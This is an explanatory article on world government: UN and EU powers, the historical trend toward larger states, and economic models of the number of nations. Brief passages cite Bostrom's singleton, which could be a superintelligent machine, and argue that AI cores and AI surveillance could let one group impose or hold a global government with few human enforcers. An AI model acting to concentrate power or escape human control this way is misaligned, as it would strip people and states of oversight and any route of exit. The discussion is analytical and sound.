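# World government, democratic states and rule by AI

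## What a global governing body is, and what exists today

A world government is a single political authority over all states, able to make binding law, raise revenue and enforce its decisions. None has ever existed. Governments today deal with each other through many international bodies, the best known being the United Nations (UN), but they keep most final decisions for themselves. Proposals for a world government date back to antiquity. Supporters have mostly wanted to end war, while critics have replied that a world state could not come about, would not be needed, or would become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Since about 2000, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that AI systems could do much of a world government's work, or could give one group enough power to impose such a government.

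### The terms

Most of the argument depends on sovereignty, the recognised right of a state to have the final say within its territory. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes his concept as supreme legal and coercive authority over a particular population and territory.

Governments that want to act together can give up varying amounts of that final say, or none. In the loosest arrangements, regulators, judges and police forces in different countries share information and align their rules, and any of them can stop. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, has described a world order built from such networks, which she prefers to global institutions that could coerce states.

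An intergovernmental organisation, the next step up, has a founding treaty, staff, a budget and voting rules, but its member states usually keep the right to refuse its decisions. *United Nations Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, classes the UN, which has 193 members, as an intergovernmental organisation. A supranational authority goes further because its decisions bind member states even when some of them object. The European Union has this power in some policy areas. The national and regional governments under such an authority are its member governments. At the far end of the scale, a world government would have authority over every state and the means to make them comply.

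Governments move along this scale by delegation, the grant of a power to a common body. Only some grants include a way to take the power back. The United States had kept the power to withdraw, so in January 2026 President Trump was able to instruct US agencies to stop taking part in, or funding, 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities.

World government is one kind of "singleton", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom also allowed for a universal, self-enforcing moral code.

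### What would make a body a government

Richard Falk, an American international lawyer, set out minimum features of a world government in 1995. He asked for compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with enforcement behind it, and some centralised leadership. The political scientist Alexander Wendt put the weight on force, and defined a world state by its global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. If Bostrom's point about taxation joins these, four powers emerge:

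- binding law, which states must follow whether or not they voted for it
- revenue that the body can collect by right
- force of its own, enough to overcome any member
- final jurisdiction, meaning the last word in disputes, including disputes about how far its own powers reach

A national government can share these powers with provinces or courts and still be a government, but not if it needs the provinces' permission each time it uses them.

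### The United Nations, power by power

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, is the part of the United Nations that looks most like a parliament. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations, which members need not follow. Resolutions on important questions require a two-thirds majority, which gives them more political weight but does not make them law.

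The Security Council can do more. It has fifteen members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and ten others serve two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The strongest of these fall under Chapter VII, which first requires the Council to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties, and may take military action if it judges those inadequate. The Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not block enforcement under Chapter VII, and the Council's decisions bind even states that voted against them or had no seat on the Council. This is a supranational power by the definition above, and it covers nearly every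 country.

The veto limits the Security Council. A decision needs nine votes, and on anything except procedure, one permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. Abstaining does not block a decision. Infobae's *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin y la reforma de la ONU* (2026), an opinion column, puts the total at about 332 vetoes by November 2026. Russia and the Soviet Union before it cast 164 of them, the United States 95, the United Kingdom 32, China 23 and France 18. The number of blocked drafts is somewhat lower, since two states sometimes veto the same one.

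So in practice the Council cannot bind its five permanent members, or any state that one of them decides to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes it as paralysed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Disagreement can also end an existing UN mission. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft resolution on Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975, and a rival Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there won only three votes. The mission closed after 35 years. Accounts of the US draft differ. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, says the peacekeepers would have left in April 2027 and a political mission would have replaced them. Erica Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* describes the same draft as a one-year extension under a different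 name. She argues that the General Assembly could use its own authority to keep some of the mission's work going.

Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment. Three of them, China, Russia and the United States, promised reform when their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention the veto and affirms the principle of state consent as paramount. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

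Final jurisdiction is weaker still, as the dispute over sanctions on Iran shows. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China say that the move was invalid and that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions, although eleven members had voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador later said that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member. The permanent members therefore disagree about whether the sanctions are in force, and no court has compulsory power to decide. The International Court of Justice, the UN's own court, hears a case between states only when they have accepted its jurisdiction.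 If the loser then disobeys, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

Under the Charter, the UN's power to raise revenue is closer to a government's than many people expect. The General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who are legally obliged to pay their shares. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22% and China 20%. The UN has trouble collecting this money. The Trump administration paid nothing in 2025, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. It paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September 2026, but at the end of that month it still owed $1.31 billion, and another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. Part of the peacekeeping debt goes back to a 1994 law in which the US Congress capped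 its share at 25%, below what the UN charges. The United States has faced few consequences for this. A member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member would keep its veto in the Security Council.

Most governments pay their UN dues. By 30 September 2026, 141 had paid in full, and a single state owed more than 90% of the regular arrears, according to an Indian delegate to the Assembly's budget committee quoted in Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*. The arrears still have a large effect on the organisation. The UN Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned that savings could not make up for unstable finances, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*. The UN cannot tax people or companies directly,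 so governments' dues are its only compulsory income.

The Charter also planned for the use of force. Under Article 43, members promised to make troops available when the Council called for them, on terms that each state would negotiate and ratify, and a committee of the five permanent members' military chiefs was to direct them. No state has ever concluded such an agreement. The UN runs peacekeeping missions with personnel lent by governments. In late October 2026, shortly before the Western Sahara mission closed, there were more than 44,000 of them from over 110 countries. The Council can also authorise states to use force, but the states supply the armies and decide whether to send them. This is close to the reverse of Falk's condition that states should disarm and the centre should be able to enforce its law.

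### Two narrower bodies

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, covers only trade, but its members went further there than at the UN by agreeing in advance to a system of rulings on their disputes. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it, so a losing government had no veto. Members enforce rulings themselves. A state that wins a case receives permission to raise its tariffs against the loser, which is more effective for a large economy than for a small one. The system also depended on members' continued consent. In December 2019 the appeals body became unable to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and from then on a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing it.

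The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. It has had a warrant out for Putin since March 2023, its first against the leader of a permanent member of the Security Council, as Diario Libre's *Declaración de Shenzhen* (2026) reports. The court has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. China, Russia and the United States are not members. Despite the warrant, Putin travelled to Shenzhen, where he, Xi and Trump jointly declared that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

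### Where the idea came from

The Italian poet Dante made the best-known medieval case in *De Monarchia*, written between about 1309 and 1313. He argued that when two rulers of equal rank fall out, someone with wider authority must judge between them, so settling every dispute requires a single emperor over all mankind. He had the Roman Empire in mind, which he believed was part of God's plan. Neither Rome nor any later empire ruled the whole world.

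By the seventeenth century the idea of a single emperor had lost its appeal. After the Peace of Westphalia (1648), European rulers settled into a system of separate sovereign states, even as they built empires overseas in the name of civilisation. Hobbes thought that people without a common power over them would live in misery, but he did not conclude that states needed a ruler above them. He argued that states protect the work and livelihoods of their subjects, so the lack of a world ruler leaves ordinary people much less miserable than the lack of a state would, and they have less reason to want one.

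In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent and irrevocable league of Europe's princes, with a congress to settle their quarrels and a joint war against any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but believed that only a revolution could bring it about and that the revolution might do more harm than the league would prevent. Kant preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, while the French revolutionary Anacharsis Cloots wanted to abolish separate states altogether. Proposals over the next century and a half often assumed that a particular group would be in charge. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "New Republic" under Anglo-American leadership, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other schemes of the time were openly white supremacist.

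World federalism became an organised movement after the Second World War. Emery Reves had attacked the nation-state as a modern Bastille in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). After Hiroshima, atomic scientists lobbied for international control of atomic energy under a federal world government. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that such a government should settle conflicts by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation with power over armaments. The Atlantic Union Committee, which Clarence Streit formed in 1949, wanted to start with a federation of democracies and admit other nations as they qualified.

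Both plans failed because of the Cold War. Soviet leaders denounced the Western proposals as a cover for "American monopolistic capitalism", and a federation could not be universal without the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also treated Streit's union of democracies as another anti-Soviet bloc. Many scholars later turned to "global governance", the looser cooperation that Slaughter describes, and Falk himself came to think that decent global arrangements were more likely, and better, without a world government.

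### The "New World Order" theory

Some conspiracy theorists believe that a secret elite is steering governments towards a totalitarian world state, which they call the New World Order. The phrase is also the title of a 1940 book in which H. G. Wells argued for a world state, and President George H. W. Bush used it in 1990 for the cooperation among states that he hoped would follow the Cold War.

The federalists signed and published their proposals, and lost the public debate. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for the secret plan, such as an authentic document, a trail of money, or a participant whose story others could confirm. The public record also makes such a plan hard to believe. Some great powers have not paid their UN dues, and they disagree about whether Iran is under sanctions. A group that controlled them could presumably prevent both. If believers reply that these conflicts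 are staged, no event could count as evidence against their theory.

Worry about global power does not depend on a plot. The historian Quinn Slobodian argues that the architects of the neoliberal economic order designed laws and institutions to shield markets from democratic control, and some scholars see an emerging world state in them. That reading is open to dispute, but critics can check it against published treaties and institutions. Bostrom's worry about a singleton does not require a plot either. If one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or offer a better example. None of those remedies would be available if the whole world had one bad government.

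It is hard to say how authority could move from states to a global body, because states have kept their armies, their treasuries and, mostly, the right to leave. They might hand these over by consent or out of fear of something worse, or somebody might become strong enough to take them. The UN depends on people who answer to national governments, such as soldiers, finance officials and the police who would have to make an arrest. A governing body with an AI operational core, meaning AI systems that carry out its analysis, routine decisions, administration and enforcement, might need far fewer of these people. Bostrom listed AI and better surveillance among the technologies that could make a singleton easier to create, and cryptography as one that could make some kinds harder to create.

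## Whether history moves towards larger states

For most of the human past, people lived in bands and villages that no outside authority governed. Today about 200 states divide nearly all the land on Earth. Several anthropologists and political scientists have measured this trend and used it to estimate when only one state would be left. Their estimates range from about 2200 to about 5300. How reliable they are depends on why political units merged in the past and whether they are still merging.

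### Why villages became states

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro concluded that farming was necessary for a state but not enough to produce one. Many archaeologists once assumed that farming produced spare food, which supported specialists and officials, and that states followed more or less automatically. But Carneiro had lived with the Kuikuru of central Brazil, a village of about 145 people whose farming was more productive than that of the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million.

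Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, defined a state as an independent unit of many communities with a central government that can tax, conscript and make law. He denied that people had ever formed one by agreement and thought war was necessary. But people had also fought in many places where no state appeared, so he compared two parts of South America to find what else was needed.

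The Amazon basin had almost unlimited farmland. Even in the more crowded districts, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. They fought to take revenge, gain prestige and capture women, but seldom for land. A defeated village could move elsewhere in the forest and farm about as well as before. War therefore scattered the villages and left them independent.

On the coast of Peru, short rivers run from the Andes to the sea through some of the driest desert in the world. Carneiro argued that events there took a different course:

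1. Villages grew and split until they had filled all the easily farmed land in a valley.
2. They added fields by terracing and irrigation, but demand for land grew faster than the supply, and villages began to fight over it.
3. Mountains, desert, sea and other villages left the losers nowhere to go. To stay on its land, a defeated village had to submit to the winner and pay tribute.
4. This produced chiefdoms, in which one chief rules several villages. Chiefdoms then conquered each other until the strongest held the whole valley and had become a state.
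5. States went on to conquer other valleys, and the largest became empires.

Carneiro called the missing condition circumscription, meaning that barriers surround the farmland. He found it along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus, and in the Valley of Mexico. The Maya and the Olmec were a problem for his theory because they built large political units in open country. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he answered that crowded neighbours can block escape just as a desert can, although the process takes longer.

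Critics of Carneiro's circumscription theory mostly doubt the part about conquest. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, objected that the theory assumes every village wanted to conquer its neighbours. They compared the kinds of warfare in societies with more and less central government and found that conquest is virtually absent among village societies, according to Widdowson's account of their work in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*. Some villages may have merged for protection instead. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) describes communities that unite because a stronger neighbour threatens to subjugate them. *Early State Formation*, a paper that rejects Carneiro's theory entirely, points out that he himself later wrote that villages formed alliances against attack.

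The disagreement affects how a world state could form. Hardly any empty land remains, so the whole planet now resembles one of Carneiro's Peruvian valleys. If conquest merged the villages, a world state would need a power able to defeat all the others. If fear of a neighbour merged them, the final merger would lack that motive, because no outside state would be left to fear. Carneiro leaned towards the conquest explanation. In an interview printed with his lecture, he said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily.

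### Counting and measuring states

Carneiro also estimated the number of independent political units over time. His 1978 figures, reported in Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), rise with the population from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. In his 2005 lecture, he put the peak at about half a million, around 1500 BC. After the peak, larger units absorbed villages faster than the remaining villages could split, and by 2005 he counted 193 units. In 1978 he had extrapolated the decline to a single unit around 2300. In 2005 he called the trend irresistible but was vaguer about the date, and thought a world state would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands.

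Nobody counted villages in 1000 BC, so these totals rest on assumptions about how people lived. A plain count also gives Monaco as much weight as China. Rein Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, avoided this problem by using an "effective number" of states, a measure that other political scientists use for political parties. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of 3.0, so the land is about as divided as it would be among three equal states. Small states hardly affect the result, which helps because the records of them are poor. Taagepera took his areas from the coloured patches in historical atlases.

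He found a long decline with three sudden drops. The first came around 3000 BC, when the first kingdoms formed in Egypt. The second came around 600 BC, as the Persian empire learned to govern distant provinces through governors it could control and messengers who travelled between relay stations. He was less sure of the third, after about 1600, when the compass and later the telegraph helped to hold overseas empires together. Measured by area, the effective number of polities may have been as high as a million before the first states. It fell to about 600 under the Persians, 30 under the Mongols and 9 in 1925, when the British Empire covered 35 million square kilometres, a little over a quarter of the land outside Antarctica. By 1995 it had risen to 24.

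Taagepera fitted a curve to these figures:

effective number by area = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

Here t is the year AD and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The effective number on this curve falls by 0.19% a year, halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. The real values lie up to ten times above or below the curve, so Taagepera also looked at the bottom edge of that range, which reaches 1 around 2600. He thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear before then, even briefly.

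The trend is much weaker when measured by population instead of land. By that measure, the effective number of states had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100. It then fluctuated without any lasting decline, returning to about 5 after 1800 and standing at 15 in 1995. Population seems the better test of political consolidation, because governments rule people. Taagepera also noted that record-breaking empires often grew by claiming desert, steppe or tundra. All such land outside Antarctica now belongs to a state, so setting a new record would require taking territory from another state or merging with one.

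### Forecasts of a world state

Others have made similar projections, and Taagepera has revised his own. Taagepera and Nemčok's *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024) extended the estimates of the effective number of states again with newer data. Their *How Top States Have Become Larger*, another chapter in the same book, extended the estimates of the largest state's share of the world's land and people. The three older forecasts in this table come from Taagepera's 1997 article.

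| Forecast | What the forecaster extended | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | The record of historical empires | 50% chance by about 2200 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of independent political units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
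| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's share of land | About 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's share of people | About 5300 |

The projected dates differ by 3,000 years, so they are not much of a guide. Raoul Naroll's early date depended partly on his assumption that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Taagepera remarked that people could have assumed the same about the British Empire seventy years earlier. He warned that extrapolation is not prediction, and that nobody had yet quantified the mechanism behind the curve. Some scholars expect a world state without relying on a precise date. Turchin (2005), in a research proposal, thought that the long expansion of states would probably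 lead to a world state eventually.

Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000, but this assumes that the future will be like the past. They attribute the sudden jumps in the size of empires to faster communication, so a new technology that let one government reach much further could produce another jump. A curve fitted to past data could not predict when that would happen.

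### Bostrom's and Wendt's arguments

Bostrom's case for expecting a singleton starts from a similar trend. Human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now includes multinational organisations and regional alliances. Bostrom argued that extending this trend points to a singleton, and he thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

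The weakness in this argument is that the last steps in the series differ in kind from the earlier ones. Chiefdoms and nation states took the final say away from the units they absorbed, but most multinational organisations and alliances, including the UN, have not. Without those organisations, the series stops at nation states, and their number has been growing. Bostrom also had reasons that do not depend on the trend. He thought that a catastrophe could build support for a common authority, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the UN, or that a decisive technological lead could let one group create a singleton.

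Wendt went further and called a world state inevitable. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, explains his reasoning. Peoples want recognition, meaning that others accept and respect their independence. Weak societies cannot count on this while great powers are free to attack them, and modern weapons and global markets leave them more exposed. They must therefore choose between domination by the strong and a common authority with power over everyone. Looser cooperation could not stop a great power that decided to use force. Each new war would convince more societies that they need a common authority.

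Wendt described five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. The world state need not be very centralised, and could leave culture and local politics alone as long as it kept states from going to war. He regarded the process as teleological, meaning that it heads towards an end point whether or not anyone is aiming for it.

Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist who also favours a world republic, does not think one is inevitable. He believes states could go on without a common government even though this will sooner or later lead to nuclear war. Such a war could also destroy the societies that Wendt expects to learn from it. Another difficulty for Wendt is that most of the peoples who have won recognition since 1945 did so by founding their own state. For him to be right, these states must eventually decide that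 they are not safe on their own, and must trust a world authority more than they trust their neighbours. So far they have shown little wish to give up their statehood.

### More states since 1945

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the 142 additions, such as Italy, Japan and Switzerland, had existed long before they joined, but most were new states that came largely out of the European colonial empires and later out of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Many countries celebrate an independence day, as Widdowson observes, because splitting has created states as often as merging has.

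The increase in the number of states is hard to reconcile with one version of Carneiro's theory. Widdowson describes a rule, proposed by the anthropologist Robert Graber, that once no empty land remains, the number of societies falls by the same factor as population density rises. The world's population has more than tripled since 1945, so by this rule the number of states should have fallen by more than two thirds.

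Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer, Alvarez and colleagues (2010) reply in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* that decolonisation has partly masked a long trend that continues. They point out that each leading power has been larger than the one before, from the Dutch to the British to the United States, and that international organisations have multiplied. The comparison between leading powers needs care, because a leading power does not govern the countries it leads. The United States has less than a third of the land that the British Empire held in 1925.

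Eighty years is also a short time on Taagepera's scale. Between 500 BC and AD 1600, the effective number by area repeatedly jumped back towards 1,000 when empires collapsed, then fell again. The rise since 1925 is small by comparison. Taagepera calculated that the figure would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet left China, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. A count of states can also miss power moving to a shared centre, as in the European Union, whose 27 members all keep their UN seats. The increase since 1945 shows that consolidation can reverse for generations, and any forecast has to explain why, but it does not refute the long trend.

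### A model of the number of nations

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offer an explanation of the size of countries that starts from a trade-off. A large country shares the cost of government among more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who live far from the capital or want something different from what the government provides.

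In the model, the people of the world are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A review of the economists' later book, *The Size of Nations*, explains that a person's place on the line represents both geography and political preferences. Someone far from the government may live a long way away or may simply disagree with it. Countries of equal length divide up the line, and each has its government in the middle. The model uses four symbols:

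- N is the number of countries.
- g is the benefit a person would get from government with no distance to it at all.
- a is the rate at which that benefit shrinks with distance, so a person at distance d loses g × a × d.
- k is the fixed cost of running one government, however many people it serves.

Each country has length 1/N. Its most distant citizens are 1/(2N) from the centre, and the average citizen is half as far away, at 1/(4N). The average loss from distance is therefore ga/(4N). All the governments together cost kN, and because the whole population counts as 1, kN is also the cost per person. The average cost is:

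ga/(4N) + kN

Adding countries lowers the loss from distance and raises the cost of government. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at the efficient number of countries, N = √(ga/4k).

Alesina and Spolaore also asked which borders would last, since people do not draw borders to minimise a world average. Suppose a border shifts and one country becomes slightly larger than its neighbour. If people at the border now prefer the smaller country, they join it and the border moves back. If they prefer the larger one, it keeps growing. A person at the border loses ga/(2N) from distance and pays kN in tax, which means the border moves back only while N is below √(ga/2k). This is the largest stable number of countries, about 1.4 times the efficient number. Majority voting pushes the number towards this limit, because most people gain from creating another country until the number gets close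 to it.

For example, let g be $1,000 a year, a be 0.8, and k be $2 for every person in the world. Then ga is $800. The efficient number is √(800/8), which is 10. The largest stable number is √(800/4), or 14.1, so at most 14 countries can last.

| Countries | Average loss from distance | Tax per person | Average total | Total at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200.00 | $2 | $202.00 | $402.00 |
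| 5 | $40.00 | $10 | $50.00 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $20.00 | $20 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 14 | $14.30 | $28 | $42.30 | $56.60 |
| 20 | $10.00 | $40 | $50.00 | $60.00 |

Going from 10 countries to 14 raises the average cost by $2.30 but saves people at the borders $3.40. This is why Alesina and Spolaore conclude that the world will generally have more countries than is efficient. A world state would be cheaper than even two countries only if k rose above $100 per person, fifty times the figure in the example.

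The two economists also conclude that democratisation leads to secessions, because a ruler who does not need the consent of distant regions can hold on to them. Free trade has a similar effect. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, argue that when trade barriers are high, a country's borders set the size of its market, so large countries have an advantage. With free trade, even a small ethnic or linguistic group can prosper in its own state. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, add that countries should tend to break up when war becomes less likely.

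The model's prediction that the number of states rises as trade grows fits the period since 1945 well. Trade grew from about 5% of world output between the wars to more than 20% in 2010, while the number of states rose, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up as the Cold War ended. The prediction fits the nineteenth century badly, because trade more than quadrupled then too, but the number of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 just before the First World War. This is probably because the model assumes that people choose their borders, while European powers were conquering colonies, and Prussia and Piedmont were uniting Germany and Italy largely through war.

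### What AI could do to the size of states

In Alesina and Spolaore's 1997 model, the efficient number of states and the largest stable number both depend on g, a and k. Alesina and Spolaore did not apply the model to AI, but AI could plausibly change a and k in ways that work against each other.

If AI systems handled tax returns, permits, benefit claims and court paperwork cheaply, a small country could afford a full government without a large civil service. That would lower k and favour a larger number of states. If k in the example fell from $2 to $0.50, the efficient number would rise from 10 to 20, and the largest stable number from 14 to 28.

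AI might also make distance matter less. Good machine translation would let people deal with a distant government in their own language, and that government could adapt its services to each region. This would lower a and favour fewer states. If a falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while k stays at $2, the efficient number of states drops to 5 and the largest stable number to 7. If a and k both fall to a quarter of their old values, neither number changes, because both depend only on the ratio of a to k.

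It is unclear whether a or k would fall further. Translation and remote services help with geographic distance, but much of the distance in the model is disagreement. Two regions that want opposite laws on abortion or religion cannot both get their way under one law, however well a government knows their wishes. This suggests that a may be harder to reduce than k, which would favour more states. But k includes the cost of defence. If a country needed its own very expensive AI systems to be safe from its neighbours, k would rise and small states would struggle.

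With k still at $2, a single world state would be the cheapest arrangement in the example only if a fell from 0.8 to below 0.016. That seems unlikely while people disagree about how to live. But the limit on stable borders assumes that regions can leave when their people want to. A government that used AI for surveillance and enforcement might be able to stop them at little cost, and could then hold together a much larger state than its people would choose.

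## How member governments have lost power to a centre by consent

The European Union (EU) comes closest to disproving Carneiro's claim that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. It has never conquered anyone, yet judges in its 27 member states must set aside national laws that conflict with European law. Thirteen American states also moved from a loose league to a federal government between 1787 and 1790 without going to war over it. In both cases the member governments agreed to the early steps, and the centre later gained powers that many of them had not expected.

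The EU grew out of a coal and steel community that six countries set up in 1952. In 1958 the same six created the European Economic Community (EEC) to build a customs union and a common market. Today the European Commission proposes laws and checks that members obey them. Ministers from the member governments vote on the proposals in the Council, and the elected European Parliament usually votes on them too. The Court of Justice interprets the laws.

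### How a court put European law above national law

Article 12 of the EEC treaty forbade members to raise customs duties on each other's goods. In September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported the chemical ureaformaldehyde from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8%. The firm argued that the duty had been 3% when the treaty took effect in 1958, and that the Dutch had raised it by moving the chemical to a new heading in the tariff. The tax authorities replied that the chemical had always belonged with glues, which were taxed at 10%, so there had been no increase. A Dutch tax tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a private firm could rely on the treaty.

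The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments argued that citizens could not invoke Article 12 in national courts. They said that it bound only states, and that the Commission or another member could already take a state to court for breaking the treaty. The Court's own legal adviser also thought that the article imposed an obligation only on states. The judges disagreed. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) cites the treaty's preamble, which mentions peoples as well as governments, and the procedure for national courts to send questions to Luxembourg, which the judges took as proof that citizens could invoke European law in their own courts. They described the EEC as "a new legal order" for which states had limited their sovereignty, though only in certain fields. They left the Dutch tribunal to decide whether the customs duty had gone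 up.

Lawyers call this principle direct effect, and it let individuals help enforce the treaty. The Commission had a small staff and had to stay on working terms with the governments it might sue. An importer who had paid too much duty had a reason to go to court, and a national judge could order a refund. The judges in Luxembourg counted on this, and wrote that individuals protecting their own rights would supervise governments effectively.

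The European Court of Justice had not yet decided what a national judge should do if a parliament passed a law that conflicted with European law after its country joined. The question arose in a dispute over an electricity bill. Italy had nationalised its electricity companies in December 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer with shares in one of them, refused to pay Enel, the new state company. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) recounts that a colleague who championed European law had encouraged him. The judge in Costa's first lawsuit consulted only the Italian Constitutional Court, which held that a later Italian law prevails over the treaty. When a second bill arrived, Costa sued again, and a different judge consulted both the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

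The Italian government called the judge's question "absolutely inadmissible", because an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. The European Court of Justice rejected this in July 1964. Its reasoning in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) is mostly about consistency. If any state could override the treaty with a new statute, European law would differ from country to country and nobody's obligations would be firm. The treaty also had special procedures for states that wanted an exemption, which would be pointless if a state could exempt itself by passing a law. The judges concluded that membership brought the member states "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". Costa himself gained little, because most of the articles he relied on gave him no rights, and the Court left the Milan judge to decide whether Enel broke the rule on monopolies.

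The rule that European law prevails over national law, known as primacy, has never been written into the treaties, although EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* calls it a cornerstone of EU law. A proposed constitution for Europe would have included it, but French and Dutch voters rejected the text in 2005, and governments instead attached a declaration on primacy to the next treaty.

So the Court needed national judges to cooperate. The political scientist Karen Alter argued in *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001) that lower courts had a good reason to do so. By sending a question to Luxembourg, a junior judge could bypass a higher court or set aside a statute that no judge in the country could previously overrule. Senior courts took much longer to accept the Court's position. The Italian Constitutional Court did so in 1984 and France's highest administrative court in 1989.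 *The 'Van Gend en Loos moment'* warns that lawyers remember the 1963 case mainly for what they believe it began, and the slow acceptance supports this. Governments could have reversed both rulings by unanimously amending the treaty, but they never did.

### How governments gave up their vetoes

Primacy matters little if one government can stop any new law. The EEC treaty was due to introduce majority voting in many areas from January 1966. French President Charles de Gaulle opposed this and a plan to give the EEC its own revenue, so he kept French ministers away from Council meetings for seven months. France returned under the Luxembourg Compromise, in which members agreed to seek a solution acceptable to all when very important national interests were at stake. France added that talks should then continue until everyone agreed. For almost twenty years, ministers seldom called a vote on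 a proposal that a government had said it could not accept.

By the early 1980s members of the European Community had abolished customs duties between themselves but still blocked each other's goods with conflicting product standards and border checks. In 1985 the Commission listed nearly 300 laws that would remove these barriers by the end of 1992. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain wanted the single market but not a new treaty. When the leaders met in Milan that June, the Italian chairman unexpectedly called a vote on whether to start treaty negotiations. Britain, Denmark and Greece lost by seven to three but joined the negotiations and ratified the resulting treaty.

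That treaty, the Single European Act, took effect in July 1987 and let ministers pass most single-market laws by qualified majority. Each country's votes depended roughly on its size, from 10 for West Germany, France, Italy and Britain down to 2 for Luxembourg. A law needed 54 of the 76 votes, so blocking one took 23, more than any two countries had together. Taxation, the free movement of people and workers' rights still required unanimity. By the end of 1992 the Council had adopted more than nine-tenths of the Commission's list.

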